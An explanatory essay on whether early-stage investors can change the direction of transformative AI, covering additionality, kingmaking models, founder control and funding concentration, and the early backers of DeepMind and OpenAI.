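# Can Early-Stage Investment Shape the Direction of Transformative AI?

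## What does it mean to say that investment steers AI?

Early-stage investment in artificial intelligence (AI) is money invested in a company or project before it has a proven product. Some investors, philanthropists and economists think the people who supply this money help decide what AI does, and therefore who benefits from it first. Others think market demand, governments, or the much larger sums invested later determine both, regardless of who invests first. The dispute is about whether early investors can steer AI, which means deliberately changing which technologies and uses people develop.

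Suppose an investor has ten million dollars and two teams want it. Both would build on the same AI model. One plans a tool to replace call-centre staff, and the other plans one to help rural nurses diagnose illness.

Both projects have close counterparts. *Ace Waves Raises $10M to Expand AI Support Agents to UK, US* (Stanislavova, 2026) describes a Lithuanian company whose AI agents handle refunds, cancellations and other support cases from start to finish. About 120 consumer brands already use them. According to OpenAI's *Horizon 1000*, OpenAI and the Gates Foundation have committed $50 million in money, technology and technical help, and aim to reach 1,000 primary care clinics by 2028, beginning in Rwanda. GeekWire reported that the tools will help with patient intake, triage, follow-up and referrals, and that the two organisations intend them to support health workers, not replace them.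 At that average cost per clinic, $10 million would reach 200 clinics.

The clinics aren't obviously the better use, since shoppers gain from quick refunds and cheap support lowers a company's costs. Saying that investment steers AI means only that the investor's choice affects what happens next.

### Transformative AI, early money and direction

Transformative AI means AI whose effects on the economy and society would be comparable to those of the industrial revolution. An early definition came from Holden Karnofsky of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, set the bar at a transition at least as significant as the agricultural or industrial revolution and described three ways to clear it:

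- AI could do all the work of human scientists in developing some other technology that drives the transition.
- AI could perform, unaided and at roughly human cost, the tasks that made up most full-time jobs in 2016, or that earned more than half of the world's wages.
- Surveillance, autonomous weapons or some other technology with AI at its centre could drive the transition itself.

None of these requires artificial general intelligence, which usually means a machine that can do every intellectual task a person can. Direction matters because they would produce very different worlds, one with cheap medical research, for example, and another with cheap surveillance.

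Economists have since taken up the term. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *The Digitalist Papers Volume 2* (2025) keeps the comparison with the industrial revolution but adds "far greater speed and scope". According to Wladawsky-Berger (2025), *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI* (Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, 2025) sets a measurable test, which is productivity growth of at least three to five times the historical rate. If the historical rate were 1 percent a year, growth three to five times as fast would cut the time it takes productivity to double from about 70 years to between 14 and 23.

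Customer support agents for online shops and triage tools are far below all of these thresholds. So a claim about steering *transformative* AI has to assume either that money spent now on ordinary products shapes the more powerful systems that follow, or that the money goes directly to the laboratories trying to build those systems.

Early-stage investment, as the term is used here, runs from the founding gift to the first large venture round. The first money may be a founding gift. OpenAI's funders had committed $1 billion by May 2016, as Karnofsky noted, but that was exceptional. Grants from EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund*, a philanthropic fund that mainly supports early work, typically run from $10,000 to $150,000. A for-profit company usually raises a seed round instead, often from venture capital funds, which buy stakes in young private companies and expect a few large successes to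 pay for many failures. Karta AI, an Indian company automating bank helplines, raised $3 million in seed funding, according to Vardhan in *Karta AI Raises $3 Million*. Larger rounds follow, called Series A, B, C and so on. Numa, whose AI answers the phone at more than 1,500 car dealerships, raised a $45 million Series C, according to Popa (2026) in *Numa raises $45M to put AI agents to work in car dealerships*. A few companies eventually list on a stock exchange, where anyone can buy their shares.

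A stake in an AI company can cost far more at a late stage than at an early one. *Former YC President, Geoff Ralston, Launches Fund for "Safe AI" Startups* (McKay) reports that the Safe Artificial Intelligence Fund (SAIF) invests $100,000 that converts into shares later, with a $10 million cap on the company's valuation. At the cap, $100,000 buys about 1 percent of the company. *Sierra raises $1.75B at a $30B valuation for AI customer service agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a Series F round in which 1 percent of Sierra, which sells AI customer-service agents, cost about $300 million, or 3,000 times as much. Much of the hope of steering AI cheaply comes from this gap, though a 1 percent stake may carry no say in what the company builds, however little it cost.

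Direction means which technologies and uses people develop, as distinct from how fast technology advances overall. In a field of 100 researchers, 60 might work on automation and 40 on tools that assist workers. Doubling both groups would change the speed of progress, while moving 20 people from automation to assistance would change its direction.

Daron Acemoglu, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, gives a grimmer example. Early twentieth-century advances in chemistry, especially those of Fritz Haber and Carl Bosch, made possible both synthetic fertiliser and the large-scale production of more powerful explosives. The fertiliser greatly increased crop yields, and the explosives killed millions of people. Spending is also a poor guide to social value. *Distorted Innovation* (Acemoglu, 2023) points out that in the 2010s Americans spent about $10 billion a year on antibiotics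 and more than $30 billion on dietary supplements, which lack good evidence of effectiveness.

Speed and direction overlap when an investment speeds up one technology but not others. An investment that brings the nurses' tool forward by three years and leaves everything else on schedule changes the order in which technologies arrive, and who benefits first depends on that order.

### The argument in four premises

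The case for steering AI through early investment needs four things to be true:

1. Funding changes what people build, or when they build it.
2. The change lasts long enough to matter.
3. What people build first decides who benefits first.
4. Being first matters.

The argument fails if any one of its four premises is false. Someone who gave each premise a 70 percent chance of being true, and treated them as independent, should give only a 24 percent chance that all four are true. The premises probably aren't independent, and nobody has real probabilities for them, but the example shows why finding each step plausible isn't enough reason to accept the conclusion.

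Whether funding changes what people build depends on its additionality, the difference it makes compared with what would have happened without it. The amount invested is a poor guide to this. If every investor had turned Ace Waves down, shoppers would still be getting refunds from AI agents, because Sierra and others sell similar ones, and Stanciuc reported that Sierra's revenue alone had passed $400 million. A tool for clinics that can pay very little probably has fewer other willing investors, so the same ten million dollars might change more there, or it might change nothing if a foundation was about to pay for the tool anyway.

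Who benefits first from a technology depends both on what people build first and on diffusion, the spread of a technology from its first users to everyone else. An investor chooses which project to fund, but its diffusion depends heavily on other people's budgets, languages and internet connections. A diagnostic aid designed for rural nurses could be used only in private hospitals in the capital for its first five years. A support agent designed for retailers could, with some adaptation, end up answering a public health helpline.

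Whether being first matters depends on what people are waiting for. A patient with an illness that is treatable this year and fatal next year cannot wait for the technology to spread, while a shopper whose refund takes twenty minutes instead of two loses very little. Companies may have a different reason to care about being first, since a firm that sells first can use its profits to stay ahead.

### Temporary and lasting effects

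How long is "long enough"? The answer depends on which claim the investor is making.

Suppose the ten million dollars puts the diagnostic tool into 200 clinics three years before it would otherwise have arrived. After those three years, the clinics have exactly what they would have had anyway, so the investment's effect on technology is temporary. That temporary effect is still enough to change who benefits first, and the benefit is permanent for anyone who survives because of it.

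A claim about the long-run future, for instance that people in 2100 will have better work because of what investors funded in 2026, requires a difference that lasts even after rivals, later investors and imitators have had decades to erase it. One possible mechanism is path dependence, the tendency of past choices to make further steps in the same direction easier or more profitable. The extreme case is lock-in, where the alternative cannot catch up without a large outside push. In a passage quoted in Butterick's *Extinction-level capitalism*, the political theorist Langdon Winner argues that early choices commonly become "strongly fixed in material equipment, economic investment, and social habit", after which the original flexibility is gone for practical purposes. If Winner is right about AI, early investors matter a great deal. But his observation is about technology in general, and it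 would take evidence to show that any particular early choice becomes fixed in this way.

In an intermediate case, the technological gap closes, but the people who had the tools first keep an advantage because they used their head start to gain wealth, market share or political power. An investor could then have a lasting effect on who is rich but not on what AI can do.

### Who makes the claim

Radical Ventures, a Toronto venture capital firm, has made the broadest form of the claim. In *Underwriting Responsible AI*, written on the firm's behalf, Morris and Rosenberg say that investment decisions made in venture capital boardrooms "will influence the AI technologies that shape future generations". This is a claim about the long run, so it holds only if the effect lasts. Their evidence is a count of significant large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots. In the previous year,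 venture-funded technology companies had produced 25 of them, and academic laboratories and non-profits had produced five. The count shows that venture money was present, but not that it changed the direction of the work. Morris and Rosenberg also describe Google and Meta as venture-backed because venture capital once funded them. That stretches the term a long way, since both were giant public companies by the time they built their AI laboratories.

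Radical has an obvious interest here. It describes itself as the world's largest venture fund devoted only to AI, and its holdings include Cohere, one of the three start-ups that Morris and Rosenberg credit with bringing AI into the mainstream. They were also launching a free framework for scoring the risks of AI start-ups. The Logic's *As AI funding booms, Radical Ventures launches new tool to help investors* places the launch just before the UK's AI Safety Summit of 2023 and reports that AI firms had raised $39.5 billion in 2,809 deals in the first half of that year. The average deal was therefore about $14 million, so a $10 million investment was unremarkable.

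Geoff Ralston, a former president of the start-up programme Y Combinator, makes the narrower claim in *How profits can drive AI safety* that investors can make AI safer by making safety profitable. Ralston founded SAIF, the fund mentioned above, which backs companies that sell products such as insurance standards for AI agents and cyber defence for small businesses. Funding such companies is a form of differential technology development, which means speeding up protective or beneficial technologies relative to dangerous ones. As the founder of a safety fund, Ralston has an interest in persuading people that safety is profitable, but concedes that some of the gravest dangers, including misaligned AI systems that threaten human existence, are unlikely to be solved by purely profit-driven approaches.

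However, a fund like SAIF needs to find safety companies that will be profitable but that other investors have not yet noticed. If safety companies clearly promise good returns, other investors should want to fund them too, and SAIF's money adds little. If they will not be profitable, profits cannot fund the safety work.

In *Steering AI to Enhance Jobs and Prepare for Future Transformation*, published by the Institute for New Economic Thinking, the economist Anton Korinek argues that the path of technology "isn't predetermined—it's chosen". Korinek contrasts self-driving vehicles, which could eliminate millions of driving jobs, with assistants that make workers more productive, such as a diagnostic system that makes recommendations for doctors to evaluate. That system closely resembles the nurses' tool. Korinek and Stiglitz (2022) had qualified a similar claim in *Steering Technological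 Progress*, writing that human decisions drive progress "for now, at least".

Korinek has no fund to promote but does have an academic interest in whether AI can be steered. According to the bookseller Schweitzer Online, Korinek directs the University of Virginia's Economics of Transformative AI Initiative, and research on steering is more useful if steering is possible. A larger problem with citing Korinek to show that investors steer AI is that the article's proposals give venture capitalists no role. The proposals are to educate entrepreneurs and developers, change taxes, direct public research money, give workers a voice in company decisions and weigh the non-monetary value of jobs. A reader could accept everything in the article and still think early investors have no influence on AI's direction.

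### The rival views

One rival view is that market forces determine AI's direction. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue in *The future of AI is already written* that the choice between automating whole jobs and assisting workers is a false one, because agents that do the entire job will be so much more useful that somebody will build them. On this view, investors can affect when this happens but not whether it does. The three too have a stake in the question, since they published the essay through Mechanize, a company that Drago describes in *Technocalvinism* as dedicated to automating the whole economy. The essay ends with an invitation to apply for jobs there.

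The other is that governments decide AI's direction. They pay for research, set taxes that affect whether a worker costs more or less than a machine, and can ban particular uses, so private investors choose only among the options that public policy leaves open and profitable. Acemoglu, who stands somewhere between the two camps, notes both the argument that governments can innovate as well as private firms and the many failed government attempts to pick winners.

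## How can an early investor change what gets built?

An early investor has five main ways to affect what people build: funding a project that nobody else would fund, funding a project sooner than anyone else would, using legal powers over the company, advising it and helping it hire, and drawing in other investors, staff and customers. But any of these can change who owns a company without changing what it builds. If a fund buys a 10 percent stake in a start-up that another fund was about to buy on the same terms, the profits go to different people but the product stays the same.

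### Funding a project that would otherwise go unfunded

An early investor can change what gets built most directly by funding a project that nobody else would fund. The project also has to differ from whatever the money would have funded otherwise. For example, saving one call-centre tool changes very little if a nearly identical one runs out of money instead.

Additionality can be put into numbers, though the ones here are only illustrative. Suppose a fund puts $10 million into a round that had a 90 percent chance of filling anyway. Nine times out of ten the company would have had its $10 million regardless, so the expected extra capital is:

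(1 − 0.9) × $10 million = $1 million

Even that $1 million comes at the expense of some other project. Suppose each dollar spent on the rural nurses' diagnostic tool produces $3 of benefit to society, and each dollar spent on the next-best project produces $2. The expected net benefit is then $1 million × (3 − 2), or $1 million. A fund that took credit for all the benefit from its investment would report $30 million.

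This simple version assumes that the fund and the investor it displaced would have spent their money equally well elsewhere. Without that assumption, the expected net benefit has three parts:

- the chance that the round would have failed, times the value of the project; plus
- the chance that it would have filled, times the value of what the displaced investor funds instead; minus
- the value of what the fund would otherwise have funded.

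If the displaced investor's next project produces only $1 per dollar, the total is $3 million + $9 million − $20 million, a loss of $8 million. If the displaced investor instead funds a second clinical tool worth $2.50 per dollar, the total is a gain of $5.5 million. So when a round would probably have filled anyway, most of the investment's effect depends on what the displaced investor does with the freed money, and a fund can do harm this way even if the company it backs does everything right.

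Nobody can observe the 90 percent, so an investor has to guess it from the number of rival offers and how often similar companies fail to raise money. The figure is probably high for AI companies in general. PitchBook-NVCA (2026), a quarterly review by the data company PitchBook and the US venture industry's trade association, found that early-stage deal conditions favoured start-ups much more in AI than elsewhere, and founders who can set their own terms usually have more than one offer.

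There may be gaps, however. In the next edition of the review, PitchBook-NVCA (2026), the investor Nisha Dua of BBG Ventures says that many funds crowd into a "commodity middle" of general-purpose AI tools and thin products built on other companies' models, because money flows through the same networks to the same types of founder. Dua's firm promotes itself as investing elsewhere, so this claim is partly marketing. If it is right, a project outside those networks could have a much lower chance of funding than 90 percent, although a project's chance could also be low because the project is bad.

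### Zava's model of kingmaking

For the nurses' tool, the chance of finding another backer depends mainly on how many investors like the idea. Hardly any investors can afford to back a company that wants to train a frontier model, one of the most capable AI models of its time, because training costs hundreds of millions of dollars before a product exists. *Kingmaking* (Marta Zava, 2026) models how the number of investors who can afford the first training run falls as its cost rises, at a rate that depends on how concentrated fund sizes are. In the model, doubling the cost removes about two thirds of the possible backers.

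Doubling the cost of a run cuts the number of investors who can pay for it by more than half because large funds are much rarer than small ones. Suppose, for example, that the number of investors who can pay a cost F follows a power law and is proportional to F^−α, where a higher α means that large funds are rarer. Doubling F multiplies the number of investors by 2^−α, which is about one third when α is 1.58. At that α, if 90 investors could pay for a $200 million run, about 30 could pay for one at $400 million, 10 at $800 million and three at $1.6 billion.

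A team that cannot pay for its first training run never has a product to sell. A small group of investors therefore selects which companies compete, before buyers can choose between their products.

This is a strong argument that investors' choices matter, but a small group of investors may choose the same direction as a large one. According to Zava, concentration improves the set of funded companies only when the few remaining investors are skilled enough to make up for the information lost by having fewer independent views. That loss is small when investors think alike. The same reasoning applies to direction. Losing the 60 investors who drop out when the cost doubles changes nothing if they would have chosen the same kinds of company as the 30 who remain, but it removes an option if one of them was the only investor who wanted a model designed for public health.

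The model also gives reasons to doubt that the remaining investors will choose well. Zava divides the price that the winning investor pays into a rational bid, a premium paid because funds have limited time to invest their money, and an error. The error comes from forgetting that the winning bidder is often the one who most overestimated the investment's value. Whether prices rise or fall as competition increases indicates which part dominates.

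Large upfront payments also reduce the benefit of stopping a project early. An investor who pays $500 million upfront cannot save the last $400 million if the first $100 million of work goes badly. Zava therefore expects companies funded under deadline pressure to have later and larger failures, rather than more frequent ones. Paying in instalments lets investors stop early, and PitchBook and the trade association report that many of the largest rounds work this way. The problem may therefore be smaller than the headline sums suggest.

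Zava concludes that policy would make a difference by changing access to compute (chips and data-centre time) rather than by regulating the capital market. One reason is that, given the shape of the cost curve, halving what a company has to pay for its first training run would triple the number of investors who could back it, whereas new rules for funds would not change that price. The weakness of this approach is that whoever decides which teams get the cheap compute also becomes a kingmaker.

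The model's scope is limited because investors can pool their money and some of them aren't venture funds. A large technology company can invest sums that few venture funds could match. The accounting firm KPMG (2026) counted $227.4 billion of venture investment worldwide in the second quarter of 2026, of which $149.1 billion was in deals that included corporate investors.

The other limit is that most AI start-ups never train a frontier model. They build on models that other companies have trained, so they need less money to start. PitchBook-NVCA estimated that 5,674 US companies, in AI and other fields, raised their first venture round in the first half of 2026, a pace that would set an annual record. The makers of the nurses' tool would also build on an existing model, so Zava's bottleneck would not apply to them.

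### Bringing a project forward

Even if a round would have filled without the fund, it might have taken longer. Suppose the 90 percent in the earlier example is made up of a 50 percent chance that the company would have raised the money at once and a 40 percent chance that it would have needed another six months. The fund's investment then brings the project forward by an average of 2.4 months (0.4 × 6), in addition to the 10 percent chance that it saves the project altogether.

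Investing earlier speeds up a project only if a lack of money was delaying it. It won't speed up a diagnostic tool that is waiting for a regulator's approval or for a more accurate underlying model. And if investors speed up every project equally, the technologies still arrive in the same order, so the direction of development doesn't change. Something like this may be happening in AI. PitchBook and the trade association report that the time between funding rounds has shortened, especially for AI companies, and that AI coding tools have sped up product development.

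### Control rights and contract terms

Control rights are an investor's legal powers over a company, such as board seats, votes and vetoes. They could let an investor stop the makers of the nurses' tool from dropping rural clinics for richer customers, but only if they cover that decision. A veto over selling the company, for example, gives no say over the product. The investor must also want something that the founders don't, and be willing to insist on it when it costs money. An ordinary venture fund with a seat on the board would probably vote to serve the richer customers.

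Founders often have to give up shares and decision-making power to attract the people and money that make a company valuable. Wasserman (2017), who tested this idea on 6,130 American start-ups, calls it a "control dilemma." If this is right, early investors should end up with a good deal of influence.

In many of the largest technology companies the opposite happened. In *The political economy of venture capital* (2025), the Oxford researcher David Kampmann used quantitative and qualitative data to study the rise of US start-up investment after the dot-com crash. He found that a small group of new venture firms played a key role in advancing founder control, because offering it helped them win deals against established rivals and make outsized gains. The main tool was dual-class shares, which give some shareholders more votes per share than others. If a founder owns 20 percent of a company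 and has ten votes per share while everyone else has one, the founder holds 200 of every 280 votes, or 71 percent. The investors who own the other 80 percent cannot outvote the founder on anything decided by a simple majority.

Kampmann attributes the spread of these terms to the winner-takes-all nature of venture capital. The terms became more acceptable because the new firms and some early founder-controlled companies did very well between 2010 and 2014. A growing supply of money from "passive" investors after 2010 also helped. Founders still hold voting control at Meta, Alphabet and SpaceX.

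Adams and Ferreira (2026) describe the same trend in *The governance of dual class firms*. They found that the share of US companies listing on the stock market with unequal voting rights rose from about 10 percent in 2000 to about 35 percent in 2025. Founder-led technology companies with venture backing made up much of the recent wave. Vanderbilt Law School's *Why have venture capitalists become so founder friendly* gives a further motive. Venture funds need a few enormous successes, so they offer founders more control, greater job security and a soft landing if the company fails, in the hope that founders will take bigger risks.

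If only Zava's small group of kingmakers can afford to back a company, they should be able to demand control over it. Work by Dhruv Aggarwal of the Yale School of Management and co-authors supports this reasoning. It attributes the growth of founder control to plentiful private money and to technological changes that reduced companies' need for it, whereas a frontier AI company needs a great deal of money. But people who can build frontier models are also scarce, so a few investors may end up bidding for a few teams. Kampmann's evidence comes largely from companies that started when launching a technology firm was far cheaper, so it cannot show whether investors or founders have more bargaining power in frontier AI.

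Zava's and Kampmann's claims can both be true, because Zava's is about who gets to compete and Kampmann's is about who makes the decisions afterwards. An investor who gives up control has to choose the right founder, because the investor can't correct the choice later. A founder with a permanent majority could keep selling to rural clinics even if later shareholders object, but could also abandon the clinics over the first investors' objections.

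An early investor's ordinary voting power also shrinks as the company raises more money. If an investor owns 10 percent after the seed round and the company sells a fifth of itself in each of four later rounds, the investor ends up with 4.1 percent. Chu (2026), in *The transformation of venture capital for incumbents, entrants, and aspirants*, cites data from Carta, a company that manages share registers, showing that since 2021 the portion sold per round has fallen by about 9 percent at the seed stage and about 40 percent at Series D and beyond. Early investors so keep more of their stake than they used to, but a larger stake helps little if the founder has ten votes per share.

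### Advice and hiring

Investors also help founders. Dua says large funds with sales teams, marketing support and help with recruitment often attract founders whose companies are doing well. Hellmann, Gansäuer and colleagues (2026) interviewed people in the industry who were adopting AI tools and concluded that investors' professional relationships let them support founders in ways that AI cannot easily replicate.

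Most of this help makes a company grow without changing what it makes. Introductions to customers can change the product, because a start-up tends to build what its first customers ask for. If a fund introduces the maker of the nurses' tool to a chain of private hospitals, the company may end up building a tool for private hospitals, which may not be what the fund wanted.

As with money, the effect of hiring depends on what would have happened otherwise. An engineer the fund finds for the nurses' tool leaves or turns down another job. If that job was at a similar medical start-up, one company's gain roughly cancels out the other's loss. If it was in online advertising, some skilled work has moved from one use of AI to another.

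A fund can go further and come up with the idea itself. J.P. Morgan's commentary in the same PitchBook-NVCA review describes funds that develop ideas in their own laboratories, or with independent ones, and turn the most promising into separate companies. The fund gets a meaningful stake at a low price, and it chooses what to build before there is a founder with other plans. This gives the investor more say over direction than any board seat. But a fund looking for the highest return will probably pick ideas that other people would soon have had, so it has the most influence on what gets built when its tastes are unusual.

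### The signal to everyone else

The venture investor Brett Calhoun writes in *Kingmaking Is How VCs Try to Buy Winners* that "capital creates signal": a very large early cheque persuades customers, job applicants and other investors that a company will win, and their behaviour then helps it to win. Investors call this kingmaking too, but it differs from Zava's model, in which rivals cannot afford to start. Here rivals can start but struggle to attract customers, staff and investors. Calhoun accepts that frontier AI needs large sums up front, but argues that investors more often use capital as a weapon, to subsidise growth and make a company's victory look inevitable.

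TechCrunch's *VCs deploy 'kingmaking' strategy to crown AI winners in their infancy* reports that kingmaking now happens much earlier in a company's life. Its example is DualEntry, which raised $90 million at a $415 million valuation within its first year. DualEntry automates routine accounting and aims to replace older business software such as Oracle NetSuite. If it beats a rival that makes nearly the same product, the signal from its funding will have decided which company owns the market for automated accounting, but accountants will get much the same software either way.

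An investor's signal can change what gets built when it moves people between fields. A respected fund that backs the nurses' tool might convince engineers and other investors that rural medicine is worth their time. This can happen even if the round would have filled anyway, because the company might otherwise have taken the same $10 million from an investor whom nobody follows. The earlier estimate of $1 million in extra capital leaves this effect out. If the fund's reputation drew another $20 million from call-centre tools to clinical ones, that shift would matter far more than the fund's own investment, but it would achieve little if the money came from other clinical tools.

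Early funding has become more concentrated. PitchBook's *Q3 2025 Emerging Tech Indicator* tracks a set of highly competitive rounds, which took 21 percent of all pre-seed, seed and early-stage money in the first nine months of 2025, up from an average of 14 percent a year from 2021 to 2024. The typical early-stage round in this group was 6.1 times as large as in the wider industry. PitchBook thinks this gap may widen the difference in how well these companies eventually do. The extra money could itself help companies succeed, or investors could just be good at spotting strong companies. Only causal studies of venture funding can distinguish these explanations.

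### How small early money is

In the first quarter of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the self-driving car company Waymo raised $188 billion between them, of which OpenAI raised $122 billion. According to *Four AI giants just raised $188 billion* (Fritjofsson and Sellers, 2026), the four companies' total was 60 percent of all venture capital invested worldwide that quarter. KPMG (2026) put the worldwide total higher, at $330.9 billion, which would make their share 57 percent.

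Venture capital stayed concentrated in the second quarter, when the ten largest deals took $105 billion of the $227.4 billion that KPMG counted. Anthropic raised $65 billion of that $105 billion, including $15 billion that investors had already committed. KPMG's total fell to $170.9 billion in the third quarter (Financial News, *AI megadeals drive venture capital to $170.9bn in third quarter*, 2026). In the United States, AI companies received 82.7 percent of the $515.8 billion invested in the first three quarters, according to Dominguez's *Global Venture Funding Hit $698B Through Q3 as Deal Count Fell 23%* (2026).

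OECD's *Venture capital investments in artificial intelligence through 2025* counts $258.7 billion of venture investment in AI companies worldwide in 2025. Early-stage deals made up just over 75 percent of the deals but only about a quarter of the money, or roughly $65 billion. The five largest deals of the year brought in nearly $63 billion, about as much as all the early-stage deals combined.

Small venture rounds make up a shrinking share of US funding because the largest rounds have grown, while the amount raised in small rounds has barely changed. Rounds under $100 million, across AI and all other sectors, accounted for 43.8 percent of the money in 2024, 33.1 percent in 2025 and 12.5 percent in the first half of 2026. That works out to about $94 billion in 2024, $106 billion in 2025 and $51 billion in the first half of 2026.

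Investors disagree about how healthy the early market is. Fritjofsson and Sellers of the venture firm Creandum say that conditions for smaller rounds remain robust, while Conor Moore of KPMG says that early-stage dealmaking has been suppressed for a long time. The steady dollar figures support Fritjofsson and Sellers, at least in the United States. But KPMG's worldwide count of venture deals at all stages fell in the second quarter to its lowest level since 2017, so fewer companies may be getting funded even where total funding is steady.

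The average early-stage AI deal in 2025 was $11.8 million, so an investor with $10 million could have funded most of one. The same amount would have been about 0.015 percent of Anthropic's $65 billion round.

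## Did early backers steer DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic?

DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all took early money from people who thought advanced AI might be catastrophic and hoped their funding would make it safer. At DeepMind, these backers saw Google promise an ethics board. At OpenAI, one of them held a board seat for a few years, and at Anthropic, they funded founders who shared their fears. None of these backers now has the votes to decide what any of the three companies builds.

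Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who made a fortune from Skype, backed two of the three companies. According to Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups*, he put more than $100 million into more than 100 start-ups in the hope of steering AI towards human safety, and said he wanted to "displace money that doesn't care". But an investor displaced from one laboratory can still fund a rival.

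### DeepMind and the promised ethics board

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. *Book Review*, an essay on Mallaby's book *The Infinity Machine*, recounts how Hassabis and Legg went to America and looked for seed money at the Singularity Summit, a gathering of people who expected superhuman AI. Legg introduced Hassabis there to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and warned early on that AI could destroy humanity. Yudkowsky had also won over Tallinn in a four-hour conversation at a San Francisco airport restaurant in March 2009.

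Tallinn joined DeepMind's board, but by his own account his fund ended up with only about 1 percent of the company. Peter Thiel's venture firm, Founders Fund, owned 27 percent of DeepMind when the company was sold (4.49 million of 16.4 million shares), according to the British company register, as cited in Pulse's *Peter Thiel's fund owned more shares than DeepMind's cofounders*. Hassabis owned 21 percent.

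The sale gave DeepMind's owners their best chance to set conditions. *Google Beat Facebook for DeepMind, Creates Ethics Board* (Efrati, 2014) reported that Google had agreed to set up an ethics board as part of the deal. The reported price was £400 million, or about $600 million. Tallinn later told The Guardian that, as far as he knew, Google's offer was not the best financially, and that DeepMind accepted it partly because of the promised board, though he did not know the details of the negotiations. If his account is right, the shareholders gave up some money for a safeguard, which an ordinary seller would not have done.

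The safeguard was weak because Google now owned the whole company. Three years after the sale, DeepMind still refused to tell The Guardian who sat on the board, what it discussed or whether it had officially met. Hassabis had said in January 2016 that the board was "progressing very well" and that its main purpose so far was to educate its members. The secrecy was DeepMind's choice, since it had named the members of a separate board for its health work, which first met in June 2016.

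DeepMind's managers then spent years seeking more independence. Their proposals included a partial spin-out and a legal structure like those non-profits use. Singh (2021), in *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?*, relays a Wall Street Journal report that Google's parent company, Alphabet, ended the talks in late April 2021. The Verge added that an ethics board "staffed mostly by senior Google executives" would oversee DeepMind's future work. A DeepMind spokesperson replied that the laboratory had operational autonomy and Alphabet's full support.

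DeepMind would probably have existed without Tallinn's 1 percent stake. This is less clear for Founders Fund's investment, because its stake was large and DeepMind's founders went to some trouble to find money abroad. But a giant technology company would probably have ended up owning DeepMind whoever its early backers were, since Facebook also wanted to buy it. Safety-minded backers can plausibly claim at most some influence on the choice of buyer and on one condition of the sale. That condition gave them no way to complain when the buyer put its own executives in charge of oversight.

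### OpenAI's donors and Open Philanthropy's board seat

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a non-profit, so its first backers were donors with no shares. They had pledged $1 billion but did not necessarily pay it all. Elon Musk, a co-founder, gave $38 million, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026), which is less than 4 percent of the pledged total. His direct donations stopped in 2017.

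OpenAI's non-profit reported $51 million of expenses in 2018, according to Fortune (2026). At that rate, the full $1 billion pledged would have lasted almost 20 years, yet OpenAI was taking money from Microsoft by 2019. Either the donors were not going to pay what they had pledged or OpenAI's plans had outgrown that sum, and both are likely.

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended giving OpenAI $30 million over three years, with no equity in return. *OpenAI — General Support* (2017) describes what Open Philanthropy hoped to get instead. Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, would join OpenAI's board and oversee its safety and governance work jointly with one other director. He planned to visit about once a week and argue for research on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), analysis of future policy problems, and high-quality basic research.

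Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from its relationship with OpenAI and relatively little from the money. It reasoned that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably matter far more than organisations that only worked on reducing risk. It also thought it was very hard to plan more than ten years ahead, so it preferred a close relationship with an important laboratory to a bet on any single line of research.

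Open Philanthropy already had close ties to OpenAI when it made the grant. Two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, advised Open Philanthropy and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy disclosed these ties. They probably made it easier for Karnofsky to be heard at OpenAI, but made it harder for outsiders to trust the judgement behind the grant.

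In *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, Hoffman (2017) calculated that Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI was larger than all its other AI safety grants combined. He argued that the money mattered less to OpenAI than the public endorsement of a respected safety funder. If Hoffman was right, the grant may have helped OpenAI recruit and raise money regardless of what Karnofsky achieved on the board.

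The grant money itself was probably not decisive. At $10 million a year, it would have covered about a fifth of OpenAI's 2018 spending, and the full $30 million would have kept the organisation going for about seven months at 2018 spending levels. Without it, OpenAI could have asked its other donors for more or looked for investors a few months sooner. AI research is unpredictable, so one additional expensive experiment might have produced the result that impressed Microsoft, but the grant would have mattered in that case only if OpenAI had no other way to pay for the experiment.

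Karnofsky's effect on the board is even harder to estimate. Open Philanthropy rightly planned to ask whether the partnership had led to "concrete differences in OpenAI's activities". But a director who persuades colleagues to spend more time on safety leaves little evidence of it, and nobody knows what those colleagues would have done without that director.

### Microsoft, the 2023 crisis and OpenAI's new structure

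OpenAI set up a for-profit business in 2019, and Microsoft invested $1 billion in it that year, 33 times Open Philanthropy's grant. The non-profit's expenses fell to $3.3 million. Karnofsky left the board in 2021, but the non-profit's directors still had full legal control over the business.

In November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. Microsoft had no vote on the board, but it offered to hire Altman and any staff who followed him. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had voted to dismiss him left the board.

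OpenAI's 2015 donors had created the kind of board that mission-minded funders usually want, one with no duty to make money for investors and the power to fire the chief executive. The board lost because the employees and the computing power could go elsewhere. But the directors acted suddenly and explained themselves badly, so a better-prepared board might have won.

OpenAI restructured its for-profit business two years later. Taylor (2025) announced in *Built to benefit everyone* that the non-profit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, would stay in control and hold a stake worth about $130 billion, and would receive more if the company reached a valuation milestone. The Chronicle of Philanthropy puts the stake at 26 percent, which implies that the whole company was worth about $500 billion. The deal, which OpenAI reached with regulators, also made it easier for investors to profit.

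So the Foundation still holds a stake in OpenAI, legally tied to the mission, that is worth about 130 times the $1 billion that early donors pledged. It is unclear whether the Foundation will use its control. Orson Aguilar, who leads a coalition of critics, asked whether it was a true foundation or "just a drawer on Sam Altman's desk". Much of its wealth exists only on paper, and one of its early grant rounds totaled $40.5 million, or 0.03 percent of the stake's value.

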